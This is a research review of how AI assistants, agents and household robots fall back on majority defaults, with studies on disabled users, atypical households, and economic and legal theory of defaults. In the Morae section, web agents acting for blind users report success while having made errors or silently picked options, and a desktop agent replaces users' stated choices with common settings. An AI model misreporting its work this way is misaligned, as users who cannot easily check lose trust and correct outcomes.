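Five participants said an assistant ignored a physical limit they had already stated, usually because it assumed a non-disabled body. A power wheelchair user had told an assistant about their muscular dystrophy while planning a diet. When they later mentioned feeling unwell, it suggested getting up and taking a walk. Another participant had named the condition that keeps them from standing, but an assistant still warned them not to stand up too quickly. An assistant gave a participant with a spinal cord injury workouts that used their wrists.

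In these cases, the user had already supplied the missing information, but the assistant still defaulted to what suits most bodies. Users can therefore bear the error of a wrong default even after making the effort to explain their needs.

Most participants found this annoying rather than hurtful, and they could reject the advice immediately. They would be less protected if an agent booked a walking tour on the same assumption, or if the mistake were about a building they had never visited. One participant did receive incorrect information about a place's accessibility.

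One participant with multiple sclerosis and an anxiety disorder asked ChatGPT which jobs would suit someone who needs gentle feedback, and it told them, in effect, to get better at taking criticism. A writing assistant also suggested changing "with" multiple sclerosis to "despite having" it in their author biography. The software had the relevant facts but applied a common attitude to disability that this user rejects. They now use ChatGPT without an account so that it can't build a profile of them.

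Twelve interviews can't show how often any of this happens. Four participants reported no disability-related failures. The group was unusually experienced with technology, and participants could describe only the mistakes they had noticed and remembered.

### What memory carries over

Assistants that save notes about their users should spare them from repeating themselves. Seven participants welcomed this, although one used a free version that kept forgetting that they were blind. Another was pleasantly surprised when ChatGPT remembered their wheelchair and suggested accessible outings without a reminder.

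But saved facts also turned up where they didn't belong. The participant with muscular dystrophy once mentioned that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. Now, whenever the assistant suggests a glass of water before bed, it adds that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver is there. For another participant, the assistant recommended the same wheelchair-taxi company in every answer about a trip. A third did research for clients, and the assistant recorded a client's details as the participant's own.

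Correcting these mistakes took effort, and some participants gave up. The participant with the bottle cap now scrolls past the line, because teaching the assistant when it applies would be more trouble than the line causes. Five participants checked important answers about accessibility or formatting before relying on them, usually with a sighted person they trusted. One texts a daughter to ask whether something looks right, so the daughter shares the work of checking.

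The researchers asked eight participants about a button on each message that would tell the assistant whether to remember it. Four didn't want the button, and one explained that they couldn't say in advance when a fact would become relevant. Users also might not know what there is to correct. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users, which found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. For 35% of the users, the memories included health information.

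### Do answers get worse when a question mentions a disability?

*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) compared answers to questions that differed only in whether they mentioned a disability. The researchers used GPT-4o to generate 234 neutral questions, such as how parents can support their children's education at home. Each question had nine other versions that named a type of disability, such as one about children with vision impairments. The researchers put all the questions to 21 models and had another model grade the answers from 1 to 10 for qualities such as relevance, accuracy and completeness.

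The disability version scored at least 5% lower than the neutral one in 49% of pairs for GPT-4o and 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across all 21 models, the share ranged from 23% to 57%. It was highest for questions about speech impairments, at 48%, and lowest for those about sensory and cognitive disorders, at 36%.

A share of 49% includes pairs in which the score fell only from 9 to 8, so it doesn't show how much worse the answers were. The shares also leave out pairs in which the disability version scored higher, and some pairs would show a fall by chance. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, Panda and colleagues compared average scores on questions about vision and found a drop far too large to be chance. But a question about teaching a blind child at home may be harder to answer well than one about teaching any child.

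Llama 3.1 8B suggested wheelchair provisions for people with visual impairments, and braille and screen readers for people with hearing impairments. It seems to have given generic disability advice regardless of which disability the question named. This error is closer to a stereotype than to a majority default, so a user who mentions a disability may avoid the default and still get advice that doesn't fit.

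All of these models are now old. In the study, larger models tended to be more accurate, so current models may make fewer such mistakes.

In *Who Gets Left Behind?* (2025), Dash, Bangera and colleagues asked 17 models 35 general questions, such as how workplaces can become more accessible, and counted how many of the same nine types of disability each answer addressed. The average ranged from about four to six types (44% to 64%), depending on the model. Three models mentioned vision in more than 90% of their answers, but few models mentioned speech in more than 30%. The answers were also most detailed on vision and mobility.

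An answer doesn't have to cover all nine types to be useful, and the researchers limited the length of answers. GPT-4.1, which ranked first, had also drafted the questions and graded the answers. Above all, the audit tested general advice, not personal tasks. A wheelchair user booking a room doesn't need the agent to consider dyslexia. The results matter for personal tasks mainly when a request is vague. If a user asks for "an accessible hotel", an agent with the same habits might check for ramps but not whether a guest who has difficulty speaking can text reception.

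Majority defaults can also make people with speech disabilities sound more like the average person and less like themselves. Some type into a device that speaks for them, and *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) argues that text suggestions on such devices can have this effect, much as GPT-4o's suggestions moved Indian writers towards an American style. When no available voice matches a user's accent, age and gender, the user has to settle for the closest one. The paper argues for a research agenda and doesn't measure how many people this affects.

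### Autistic users and masking

Many autistic people hide their autistic traits to fit in, a tiring practice known as *masking*. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT affects masking. They collected 3,984 posts about ChatGPT and autism from Reddit, X and Tumblr, and looked for common themes in the first-person accounts.

Some users had ChatGPT soften messages that colleagues might find rude. One user had raised a problem three times in a week, received only vague replies, and wanted to point this out to a colleague. ChatGPT turned this into a calm note asking the colleague to take the lead. The user wanted the default here, which is the tone most office workers expect.

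Other users came to regret relying on it. One used ChatGPT more and more because it got good results, until they couldn't send an email without it. They felt that algorithms were talking to people through them, and called this the "ultimate masking". Ma and colleagues call it *automated masking*. The emails worked, so a measure of task completion would record no loss. The study reports no rates, and people who post about a tool may feel more strongly about it than those who don't, so we can't tell from the posts how many autistic users feel this way.

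In *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, Gupta and Buryi (2026) tested whether models encourage masking less when given information about a user's neurodivergence. They asked OpenAI and Anthropic models 24 questions, some of which were about how to force oneself to be more "normal". They also invented four profiles of users with autism, ADHD, dyslexia, or both autism and ADHD. The models received either no information about the user, a profile, or a profile with instructions on how to adapt. One instruction was not to recommend imitating people without these conditions. Two AI judges then scored how strongly each answer encouraged masking, from 0 to 4.

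| Information given to the model | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Profile only | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Profile and instructions | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The profile alone changed the style of the answers. For example, the models used words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" less than a quarter as often. But they encouraged masking about as much as before until they were instructed not to. In the interviews, too, naming a condition didn't always change the assistant's advice.

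Scores were low throughout, so strong encouragement to mask was uncommon even without a profile. A lower score isn't better for everyone, since an autistic person preparing for a job interview may want help appearing conventional. Withholding that help would also rest on a guess about what autistic people should want.

Gupta and Buryi cite an analysis of 61 Reddit communities whose members often found that an assistant's usual answers didn't suit them. Many worked around this by writing instructions that described their condition and preferences, which is extra work for the user.

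### Agents that act for blind users

An agent acting for a blind person can fail because it can't operate the software or because it wrongly guesses what the person wants. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) separated these two causes. For a week, four blind or low-vision people used an agent that operates websites for tasks such as shopping, booking travel and editing documents. The researchers then reviewed the 576 requests that the agent could in principle have carried out.

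| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent didn't finish | 92 |
| The agent finished the task correctly | 189 |
| The agent reported success but had made an error in carrying out the task | 113 |
| The agent reported success but had left important details blank or at the website's default | 107 |
| The agent reported success but had picked one of several options that fitted the request | 75 |

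The last two rows are the 182 silent defaults. In one case the user asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, and the agent chose one of several at the same price without mentioning that they had different flavours and ratings. The researchers counted this as a failure because the user had no say, although some users may have been happy with the choice. So 182 is the number of guesses the agents made without asking, and an unknown number of them were wrong.

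A sighted person giving the same instruction would leave the same gap but might see the other flavours on the screen. Follow-up interviews showed that in 95% of the situations where the agent acted without asking, participants had not realised that other valid options existed. The paper doesn't state how many situations this covers, and four people are too few for a reliable rate. The finding is still the most direct sign that blind users may rarely notice a silent default. The agent ran on GPT-4 by default, and newer agents ask more often. In a later test, OpenAI's Operator paused at about 59% of the points where it needed the user's input.

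*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studied desktop software instead of websites. Eight blind people used an agent for three weeks in programs such as Word and Excel, and gave it 1,258 commands. The agent, running on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of them. The researchers later tested four other models on the same commands, and these completed between 38% and 49%.

Most of the failures came from a lack of skill. In about a quarter of the 597 unsuccessful attempts, the agent tried to use a control that wasn't there or clicked in the wrong place, and in about a fifth it couldn't find an option hidden behind a menu. In another 17%, it made a wrong assumption about the software, not the user, by following a procedure it had learned from a different situation, such as using Word's steps in OneNote.

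In 68 attempts, or 11% of the unsuccessful ones and about 5% of all commands, the agent chose a common option even though the user had asked for something else. For example, some users asked for custom page margins and the agent chose "Normal" or "Narrow" instead. As with the walk suggested to the wheelchair user, the default replaced something the user had said.

The study had no sighted participants, so it can't show that the agent served blind people worse than sighted people. A sighted user's custom margins would presumably have come out wrong just as often, but a sighted user might see the mistake on the page, while a blind user has to look for it with a screen reader. The success rate also covers only the tasks people chose to try. Some avoided banking and personal documents, and some stopped asking for a type of task after the agent had repeatedly failed at it.

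Blind users have a harder time following what an agent does, partly because developers have built agents to work as sighted people do. For *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday computer tasks. The sighted people mostly used a mouse, while the others mostly used a keyboard. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78% of the tasks working in its usual way, 42% when limited to the keyboard, and 28% when it saw only a magnified part of the screen, as some people with low vision do.

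The lower figures matter when an agent and a blind user have to share the work. If the agent gets stuck halfway through a form, a sighted user can watch it and take over the mouse, but a screen-reader user may not know where it stopped. The figures aren't success rates for blind users, since an agent can use the mouse on a blind person's behalf.

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Assistive Agents Need Accessibility Alignment*, trace such problems to developers' tendency to assume that users can quickly check an agent's work, recover from its mistakes by trying again, and see what the agent sees. A blind person who asks an agent to read a medicine label may be unable to do any of these, and can't safely try a dose to find out whether it is right. The paper draws on 778 examples of tasks from 417 publications. About a third of the tasks involve getting around safely, and about another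 third involve reading. The examples describe what blind people need help with rather than observed failures, so they don't show how often agents go wrong, though they support the claim that checking is often hard.

### Websites that shut out other people

A default can also harm people who never instructed the agent. Suppose the owner of a guesthouse asks an agent to build a booking page and doesn't mention accessibility. The page looks fine to the owner, but if its calendar works only with a mouse, a blind customer who uses a keyboard can't choose the dates. The customer bears the harm, and the owner, who could have the page fixed, is unlikely to notice the problem. A business with a legal duty to accommodate disabled customers could breach that duty this way without knowing.

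Dash and colleagues summarise several studies of AI-written code. Aljedaani and colleagues reported in 2024 that 84% of the websites ChatGPT generated had many accessibility problems. ChatGPT fixed 70% of the problems when the researchers asked it to repair the sites. In a 2025 study by Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-4o's code often failed the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a widely used standard, unless the researchers gave it further guidance. Detailed feedback and screenshots helped, but the more complex problems still needed an expert.

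Asking for accessibility in the original request doesn't reliably solve the problem. Rabelo and colleagues found 540 accessibility problems in Android app screens written by language models, and explicit requests for accessibility sometimes led to more errors. Today's coding agents are much more capable than the models in these studies, so error rates may well have fallen. Human developers also build many inaccessible websites, and models learn from their code.

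### What disabled people gain

An agent that often guesses wrong can still be better than the alternatives. Peng and colleagues compared their agent with a screen reader used alone. Participants completed 40% of the tasks with the agent and 25% without it, and averaged 42 seconds per task instead of 217. On these figures, a blind user who noticed the agent's wrong guesses could correct quite a few of them and still save time.

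The people in the other studies also had good reasons to use AI. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants has ChatGPT read out PDFs that a screen reader can't handle. An autistic user in Ma and colleagues' collection typed that they were overwhelmed at a public pool and got help immediately. Others liked asking for support without wearing out their friends and family. Users may also have to explain somewhat less than before. A blind participant said they no longer have to tell an assistant they are blind before asking which jar is the garlic salt.

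AI can also protect privacy. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in which 60% of respondents said they would prefer an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI reader if it shared the images with a technology company. Without an AI agent, even an imperfect one, someone who can't read their own bank statement usually has to show it to another person.

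## What do majority defaults cost households that differ from the usual pattern?

Couples living with their children make up less than a quarter of households in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. An agent that assumes this kind of household will therefore often be wrong, but nobody knows how much this harms people. There is less evidence than for culture and disability, and it consists mostly of household statistics, tests of robots tidying simulated homes, and studies of the stories and advice that language models write.

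### How common is the default family?

In 2025, 47% of American households were married couples, and about 37% of them had their own children under 18 at home, according to *Census Bureau Releases New Estimates on America’s Families and Living Arrangements* (2025). Multiplying the two shows that about 17% of all households were married couples with children under 18 at home. The British figure below comes from a similar calculation using data from ONS, the UK's national statistics office. The European figures come from Eurostat's *23.4% of EU households had children in 2025* (2026).

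| Share of households in 2025 | One adult and nobody else | Couple with children |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 29% | 17% |
| United Kingdom | 29.5% | 23% |
| European Union | 37.5% | 14.7% |

The American figure for couples leaves out unmarried ones, so the true share is somewhat higher. But in all three places, living alone is more common than living as a couple with children. About 40.5 million Americans lived alone by 2026, according to International Business Times' *Census Bureau Finds Three in 10 U.S. Households Now Consist of One* (2026). The two-parent family is familiar, but it isn't strictly a majority default because it isn't the most common household. More specific versions of it fit even fewer households. If British couples have two children as often as other families with dependent children do (41%), couples with exactly two children make up about 9% of households.

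The default looks better when we count people instead of households, because families with children are large. Calculating roughly from the ONS figures, just over a third of people in the UK live in a couple with dependent children. The default is also more likely to be right when a request includes the word "family", since someone who lives alone is less likely to use it. Even so, only 38% of American families had their own children under 18 at home in 2026, according to *American family life has changed dramatically in 50 years* (McFall, 2026).

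An agent that assumes two parents in every European household with children would be wrong much more often in Estonia than in Slovakia. Households with only one adult make up 40.6% of households with children in Estonia and 3.1% in Slovakia, according to Eurostat's *1 in 8 EU households with children rely on one adult* (2026).

Some households are hard to find even in official data. The ONS definition of a lone parent doesn't distinguish between a mother who has her children all the time and one who shares them with their father. The National Center for Family and Marriage Research, an American institute, found that one in ten children lived in a stepfamily, but its *Children's Family Structure, 2025* leaves out children in same-sex families because the samples are too small. Same-sex couples made up about 1% of American households in 2020, or 1.2 million, according to Axios' *People living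 alone on rise as coupled households decline, Census data shows* (2023).

Researchers who invent households for simulations and tests sometimes leave out minors or same-sex couples. *ProfileFoundry* (2026), a collection of synthetic people for testing agents, has eight types of American household, including multigenerational households (4.5%), but every son or daughter in them is an adult, normally aged 18 to 28. A test using these households can't show whether an agent forgets that a family needs a cot. *Building a large synthetic population from Australian census data* (2020) treats every marriage as heterosexual for simplicity, although the census recorded same-sex couples.

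### A robot that tidies by majority vote

Researchers can't score a robot that tidies a house after a party without instructions until they decide where each object belongs. For *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) decided this by surveying 372 people on Amazon's crowdwork site.

The researchers showed each person an object, such as a salt shaker, and a room. The person sorted the room's furniture and appliances into places where the object would be after tidying, places where it might be in a messy house, and places where it was unlikely to be. Ten people judged each combination of 268 kinds of object and 17 kinds of room. A place counted as correct if more than half of the ten chose it.

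According to the survey's instructions, the aim was "to capture the diversity in preferences", but Housekeep's main score discards that diversity. Suppose eight of the ten raters accept the top cabinet for mugs and three accept a low drawer. A robot scores 1 for using the cabinet and 0 for the drawer. Housekeep also has a softer score, equal to the share of raters who accept the location, which would be 0.8 for the cabinet and 0.3 for the drawer. This score reflects the minority's preference, but the robot still does best by using the cabinet every time.

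Two other decisions hide some of the disagreement. The researchers measured agreement using only the eight out of ten ratings that agreed best. They also left out of each simulated home any object that had no correct place there, including objects on which raters were too divided to form a majority. Raters agreed most about tools, stationery and sports equipment, and little about fruit, packaged food and medicines.

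In a home arranged for a wheelchair user, a robot that puts the mugs in the top cabinet gets full marks, even though the resident can't reach them there. Even a resident who notices the mistake may be physically unable to move the mugs back, and the robot may repeat it every evening.

A kosher kitchen keeps separate dishes for meat and dairy. Housekeep's survey asked about plates in general, so one cupboard can count as correct for all of them. If a robot put all of a kosher family's plates in that cupboard, the family would have to sort them again, and might serve food on the wrong plate if they didn't notice the mix-up.

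When flatmates keep their food on separate shelves, the right place for a box of cereal depends on who bought it, and the survey didn't specify owners. Housekeep's objects also include antidepressants. Someone who keeps theirs in a bedroom drawer, out of their flatmates' sight, would lose some privacy if a robot moved them to a shared cabinet.

These consequences follow from the scoring rule, but no one has observed them. Housekeep's robot, from 2022, worked only in simulation. It put just 23% of unfamiliar objects in a place that most raters accepted, so it usually failed to match even majority preferences, let alone unusual ones.

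### Learning from the household's own shelves

An older method starts from how a household has already arranged its things. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, gathered preferences from more than 1,200 people about which toys or groceries to store together. Their program then predicts, roughly on a scale from 0 to 1, how much a new user wants two items in the same container:

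prediction = μ + b(pair) + b(user) + s · t

Here μ is the average rating over all users and pairs. b(pair) is higher for items people generally keep together, such as salt and pepper, than for items they don't, such as candy and vinegar. b(user) reflects whether this user groups things more than others do. The last term measures how well the pair fits the user's own way of organising, which the robot infers from objects already on the shelves.

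Suppose the average is 0.4, and people are keener than usual to keep two cooking pans together, which adds 0.4. The total is 0.8, so the robot would put the pans in the same cupboard. For a kosher family that uses one pan for meat and the other for milk, the last term might be −0.7. That would lower the total to 0.1, and the robot would keep the pans apart.

If the robot has seen nothing of a user's shelves, it can't estimate the two terms specific to that user, so it predicts what people do on average. The method also relies on other people in the data who organise their homes similarly. If nobody in the data keeps a kosher kitchen, the robot can copy the separations it has seen in the user's kitchen but will struggle to extend them to a new pan.

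The program doesn't need to know why the user arranges things as they do. It would put a wheelchair user's new cup on the low shelf because the other cups are there. But knowing the reasons helps when a robot encounters an unfamiliar object or room. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) studied these reasons in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*. They had 63 people arrange objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, then rate statements about why they had put things where they did.

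The answers supported four reasons for where people put things: where they fit the space, where people can easily reach what they use often, near related items, and where most people would expect to find them. Housekeep's score most closely matches the last reason. Fashae and colleagues' planning program gives each reason a weight that can vary by user, so it can represent a household that cares a lot about reach and very little about what others expect.

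But weights alone wouldn't protect the wheelchair user. The program's formula for convenience gives each storage place an accessibility value between 0 and 1 and puts frequently used items in the most accessible places. If a developer sets those values for people who can stand, the top cabinet may get a high value. If a wheelchair user then told the robot that reach matters most, it would be even more likely to put their mugs there. The kosher family would do better, because the formula for related items can include pairs that should be kept apart.

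### What language models assume about families

Most of the available tests concern couples. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, for love stories about a nurse. When the opening didn't give the nurse's gender, the model usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. Specifying a female nurse changed little, while specifying a male nurse produced more same-sex couples. Even when a story began with a nurse "and his partner", though, the model sometimes made the nurse a woman.

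The same assumption can alter what a user has written. *ProText* (2026) tested how models handle gender when they rewrite longer texts. In one text, Eli Thompson cooked dinner for "the husband", which a GPT model changed to "her husband". Eli is usually a man's name, so the assumption that a husband has a wife seems to have outweighed the name. If an agent made this change in a note to a hotel, the staff would expect a woman. The researchers found this kind of error while looking for others. All the gender mistakes they found this way affected 2.2% of the data, so the rate for couples alone must be lower.

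Asking a model for its opinion wouldn't reveal the problem, just as asking models to define the Indonesian word *malu* didn't. *Revealing Fine-Grained Values and Opinions in Large Language Models* (2024) contains arguments generated by two of Meta's older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, that love rather than gender is the foundation of a family.

The evidence on parents who live apart or alone is mostly about stereotypes. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) gave models a scenario from Czech family law in which one parent had a problem, such as violence towards a partner, and asked how to divide the parenting time. For every problem except intravenous drug use, the models gave a mother more time than a father in the same position. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) found that stories models wrote in South Asian languages tended to show married people as happy, single men as lonely and single mothers as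 stigmatised.

None of these studies gave an agent a practical task and checked whether the result suited the household. The table lists some guesses that could go wrong, with the closest evidence for each.

| Household | A guess that would fail | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex parents | A school form needs one mother and one father | Love stories and rewritten texts |
| Single parent | A second adult will share the driving | Stories in South Asian languages |
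| Shared custody | The children are free every weekend | Advice on dividing parenting time |
| Several generations | Two bedrooms are enough | No published test seems to exist |
| Live-in carer | Only relatives need a bed | No published test seems to exist |
| Person living alone | A meal kit for four is good value | No published test seems to exist |

The harm in these cases would vary widely. Someone who lives alone can freeze the three extra portions of a meal, a small inconvenience that recurs every week. If an agent books flights for a weekend when the children are with their other parent, the user may lose the fare or have to negotiate with the former partner, who then shares the work of correcting the error.

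### Several people behind one account

Members of a household often share a shopping account, a speaker or a robot. An agent that learns from the account may then base its defaults on the person who set it up, instead of on a wider population, and serve the rest of the household poorly.

Suppose four flatmates share an agent that buys groceries. Three drink cow's milk, and the fourth, who owns the account, drinks oat milk. An agent that knew nothing about them would probably buy cow's milk, which suits three of the four. Once it has learned from the owner's corrections, it buys oat milk, which suits only the owner. The owner then stops correcting it, so its record looks better.

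A company that hears only from account holders can overestimate how often its agent guesses correctly. If the guesses are right 95% of the time for the account holder and 70% of the time for each of three other people in the household, the household average is about 76%, but the company will see 95%.

Other household members may also find it harder to correct a mistake, because approval requests presumably go to the account holder. A grandmother who needs incontinence pads would have to ask the son whose phone controls the shopping, so she would have to disclose her need to her family as well as to the agent. Storing several people's details in one memory can cause further errors, as it did for the disabled researcher whose assistant saved a client's details as the researcher's own.

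There seems to be no published measurement of how an agent's errors fall on different members of a household. The closest work, *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), concerns belongings. It starts with the example of a robot that serves coffee in the wrong mug because it doesn't know whose mug is whose. The system lets the robot see through the user's smart glasses and ask who owns an object and how they use it. Eighteen people tried it in a simulated home, in an experiment that compared ways of teaching the robot. The experiment didn't address what a robot should do when two residents give it conflicting answers about where a shared pan belongs.

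An agent might favor one partner in such a disagreement. *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) gave models disputes between partners about things like chores, money and childcare, and found that their verdicts could depend on the gender of the partners' names. The effect varied widely between models. For chores, the overall bias score was 0.55 for Zephyr and 0.02 for Flan-T5, where 0 means no bias. Both models are much less capable than today's agents, and judging a dispute is different from shopping, but a couple who share an agent may still want to know whether it tends to favor one of them.

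## Is the majority default still the best single choice, and is it fair?

If an agent knows nothing that sets one user apart from another, its developer has to choose one value for all of them. The most common value saves the most effort when a wrong guess is about equally bad for everyone. When a wrong guess is much worse for the minority, giving everyone the minority's value can do less harm. Fairness is a separate question, because the total harm can be low even when a few people bear all of it.

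### The case for the most common value

Suppose 70 of 100 hotel guests want an upstairs room for the view, and 30 want one on the ground floor. Every guest notices which room the agent has picked, and changing it takes a minute. If the default is upstairs, 30 guests have to switch, compared with 70 if it is the ground floor. Everyone ends up with the right room either way, but the majority default saves 40 minutes in total.

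Another advantage of the majority default is that a company can find the most common value by counting, without storing anyone's medical history or religion. The agent also doesn't have to stereotype anyone.

In 2003 the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a general rule of this kind, to choose the default that the fewest people opt out of. They argued for it informally, and *Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, 2020) later worked out mathematically when the rule is right. The paper's main example is an employer who sets one default savings rate for a workforce. Each employee has an ideal rate, and changing the default takes some effort.

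If every employee changed the default, each would get their ideal rate but have to make the effort of changing it, so the total loss would be the same wherever the employer had set the default. The employer can reduce that loss only through the employees who keep the default. They avoid the effort but accept a rate that is slightly wrong for them.

Suppose the effort of changing the rate is worth $30. An employee will keep the default if the wrong rate costs them less than that. Those whose ideal rate is exactly the default lose nothing, and those who only just decide to keep it lose almost $30. For small differences, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the ideal rate, so the average loss is a third of the maximum, or $10. On average, an employee who keeps the default therefore saves $30 of effort, loses $10 from the wrong rate, and is $20 better off.

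This gain is about $20 wherever the employer sets the default, as long as opting out is fairly easy. The employer therefore does best by choosing the default that the most people will keep.

But for an employee who finds changing twice as hard, the effort is worth $60 and the average gain is $40, so keeping that person at the default is worth as much as keeping two of the others. The general answer is therefore *weighted opt-out minimisation*. The employer should choose the default that the fewest people opt out of, after giving each person a weight:

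weight = η × (1 − 1/(3β))

Here η is the person's cost of changing divided by the average cost, and β measures how accurately they judge that cost. A β of 1 means they judge it correctly. Someone with a β of 0.5 treats $30 of effort as if it were $60, so they accept losses of up to $60 to avoid it. Their average loss from keeping the default is $20, so they gain only $10. If β is below 1/3, people keep defaults that leave them worse off on average. The employer should then pick a default so unsuitable that most people change it, which comes close to making them choose for themselves.

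The weights make no difference if what people want is unrelated to how hard they find it to change a default and how much they exaggerate that effort. If what they want is also unrelated to how much a mismatch hurts them, and they don't exaggerate the effort too much, the best default is the most common ideal value.

Many of an agent's guesses are between separate options, such as two beds or three. If changing the default takes little effort, nearly everyone who keeps it does so because it is exactly right for them. They avoid all the effort of changing it and lose nothing, so Bernheim and Mueller Gastell's weight becomes η, however much people exaggerate.

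Their simulations suggest when the weights matter. In one, ten equal groups ranged from people who wanted a low savings rate and could change it easily to people who wanted a rate ten times as high and found changing ten times as hard. The researchers measured how much each rule improved on a default of zero. The unweighted rule never achieved 95% of the possible improvement, because it gave too much influence to people who could easily have changed the default. The weighted rule achieved more than 99% whenever more than 51% of people opted out. But when the link between what people wanted and how hard they found changing was weak, the two rules performed about equally. A company can therefore ignore small differences in how hard its users find corrections, but not large differences that are linked to what users want.

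### When the minority's value is the better default

In the first hotel example, every guest noticed the default and could change it in a minute. Suppose instead that some guests discover the default only on arrival, and that many of the 30 who want the ground floor can't manage stairs. Counting both the mistakes guests correct and the ones they don't, the average harm from a wrong room is now 10 for each of those 30 guests and 3 for each of the 70 who want a view.

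| Default | Who gets the wrong guess | Loss for each of them | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstairs | 30 guests who want the ground floor | 10 | 300 |
| Ground floor | 70 guests who want a view | 3 | 210 |

The minority's value is now the better default, even though it is wrong for more than twice as many people. An agent scored on accuracy would still book upstairs, because that choice is right 70% of the time instead of 30%.

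With these losses, the ground floor is the better default whenever more than 23% of guests want it (3/13). If only 10 of the 100 guests wanted it, the total loss would be 100 with the upstairs default and 270 with the ground-floor default. Weighting helps a minority only if the group is large enough, or its losses severe enough, to outweigh the inconvenience to everyone else. A minority of 1% would need to lose more than 99 times as much per person as the majority.

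The calculation also works only if losses can be compared between people. A company can add up lost minutes and deposits, but it has no obvious way to compare a missed view with the humiliation of being carried up a flight of stairs.

Silent defaults also cause a problem for the economic theory, because Bernheim and Mueller Gastell assume that people know what the default is and will change it if the mismatch is bad enough. They point out that their results don't apply to people who never opt out, and a user who doesn't know about a default can't opt out of it. For these users, the best default is the one that does the least total harm, regardless of how many of them would have changed it.

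Even when people can see the default, counting opt-outs can mislead if people's preferences fall into two groups. In some simulations, preferred savings rates peaked at about 2% and 3%. When changing the default was difficult, the default that the fewest people changed lay between the two peaks, tolerable to both groups but ideal for few people. A rate near the higher peak would have left people better off overall. In the worst of these cases, even the weighted rule achieved only 75% to 80% of the possible improvement.

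### One option for everyone, or free choice?

A default that the user never discovers works like a mandate, since the user gets that option regardless of what they want. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) analyses when mandating one option is better than letting people choose for themselves and make mistakes. In its framework, the loss from any policy is the chance that a person ends up with each wrong option, multiplied by how bad that option is for them, averaged over the population.

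They prove that if people's choices are unrelated to what suits them, the best mandate is at least as good as free choice. People who choose blindly get a mixture of better and worse options, and a mixture can't be better than the best option in it. If the 100 hotel guests picked rooms by tossing a coin, half of each group would get the wrong room, and the total loss would be 255 (35 × 3 + 15 × 10). If everyone got the ground floor, the total loss would be 210.

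Letting guests choose can be better even if four in five of them are guessing. Suppose a share α of each group picks the right room and the rest toss a coin. The total loss is then 255 × (1 − α), which is below 210 once α exceeds about 18%.

Manski and Sheshinski assume that offering more options imposes no burden, but answering an agent's question takes effort. If that effort lowered each guest's welfare by 1, free choice would beat the mandate only if more than 57% of guests chose well. If it lowered welfare by more than 2.1, the mandate would be better even if every guest chose well.

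A company may not know how well its users would choose. Suppose upstairs suits 70% of guests and the ground floor suits the other 30%. If guests chose for themselves, anywhere from none to all of them could get a suitable room, depending on how well they chose. Manski showed in 1997 that when the two shares add up to 100%, as they do here, the company can't narrow that range from the shares alone.

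For this reason, Manski and Sheshinski doubt that planners usually know enough to identify the best policy, and they want economists to treat the planner's rationality as limited too. They also complain that behavioural economists have done much more to document mistakes than to measure the harm they cause. Research on AI agents has also done much more to document mistakes than to measure their harm.

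Their results apply to mandates. They think judging the effect of a default that people can change requires knowing the context. The comparison is therefore most useful for guesses that users are unlikely to notice, such as which floor a room is on.

### How courts fill gaps in contracts

Courts filled gaps in people's instructions long before AI agents did. When a contract doesn't cover the point in dispute, a judge may supply the missing term. A *majoritarian default* is the term that most parties to such a contract would have wanted. The usual economic argument for it is that most parties can leave the term out and save the cost of negotiating it.

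Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner questioned this reasoning in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). They pointed out that the majority may be more likely to write its preferred term into the contract than the minority is. A default that suits the minority can then leave more people with the contract they want. Lawyers call this a *minoritarian default*. (Ayres and Gertner are better known for *penalty defaults*, which neither side wants and which push the parties to state their own terms.)

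Suppose 70 companies want term A and 30 want term B. The companies that want A have lawyers, and 90% of these companies would replace an unsuitable default. Only 20% of the companies that want B would. If A is the default, 76 companies end up with the term they want (70 + 6), compared with 93 if B is the default (30 + 63).

In this example, the minority's term is the better default even though every wrong term does the same harm, because the majority is better at correcting mistakes. AI agents may face similar situations. Blind users, for example, may be less likely than sighted users to notice a default that an agent fills in without telling them. When two groups prefer different defaults, there is a case for using the one preferred by the group less likely to notice a mistake.

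Finding the best default requires a lot of information, however. In *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, Schwartz and Scott argue that many parties will leave a gap for a court to fill only if the court's rule is acceptable across very different lines of business. The more the parties differ, the fewer such rules there are. A company building an agent for billions of people has the same problem on a larger scale.

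In *Democratic Defaults*, Stone agrees that the argument from efficiency is weak when parties differ a lot, but defends majoritarian defaults on other grounds. Stone argues that the two parties have the authority to decide what is fair between them, and that a court should help them do so without imposing its own view. Judges see many disputes, so they know what is reasonable in a typical case. A default based on that knowledge gives the parties a neutral starting point for discussion and a reasonably fair result if they can't agree, without prejudging anything unusual about their relationship.

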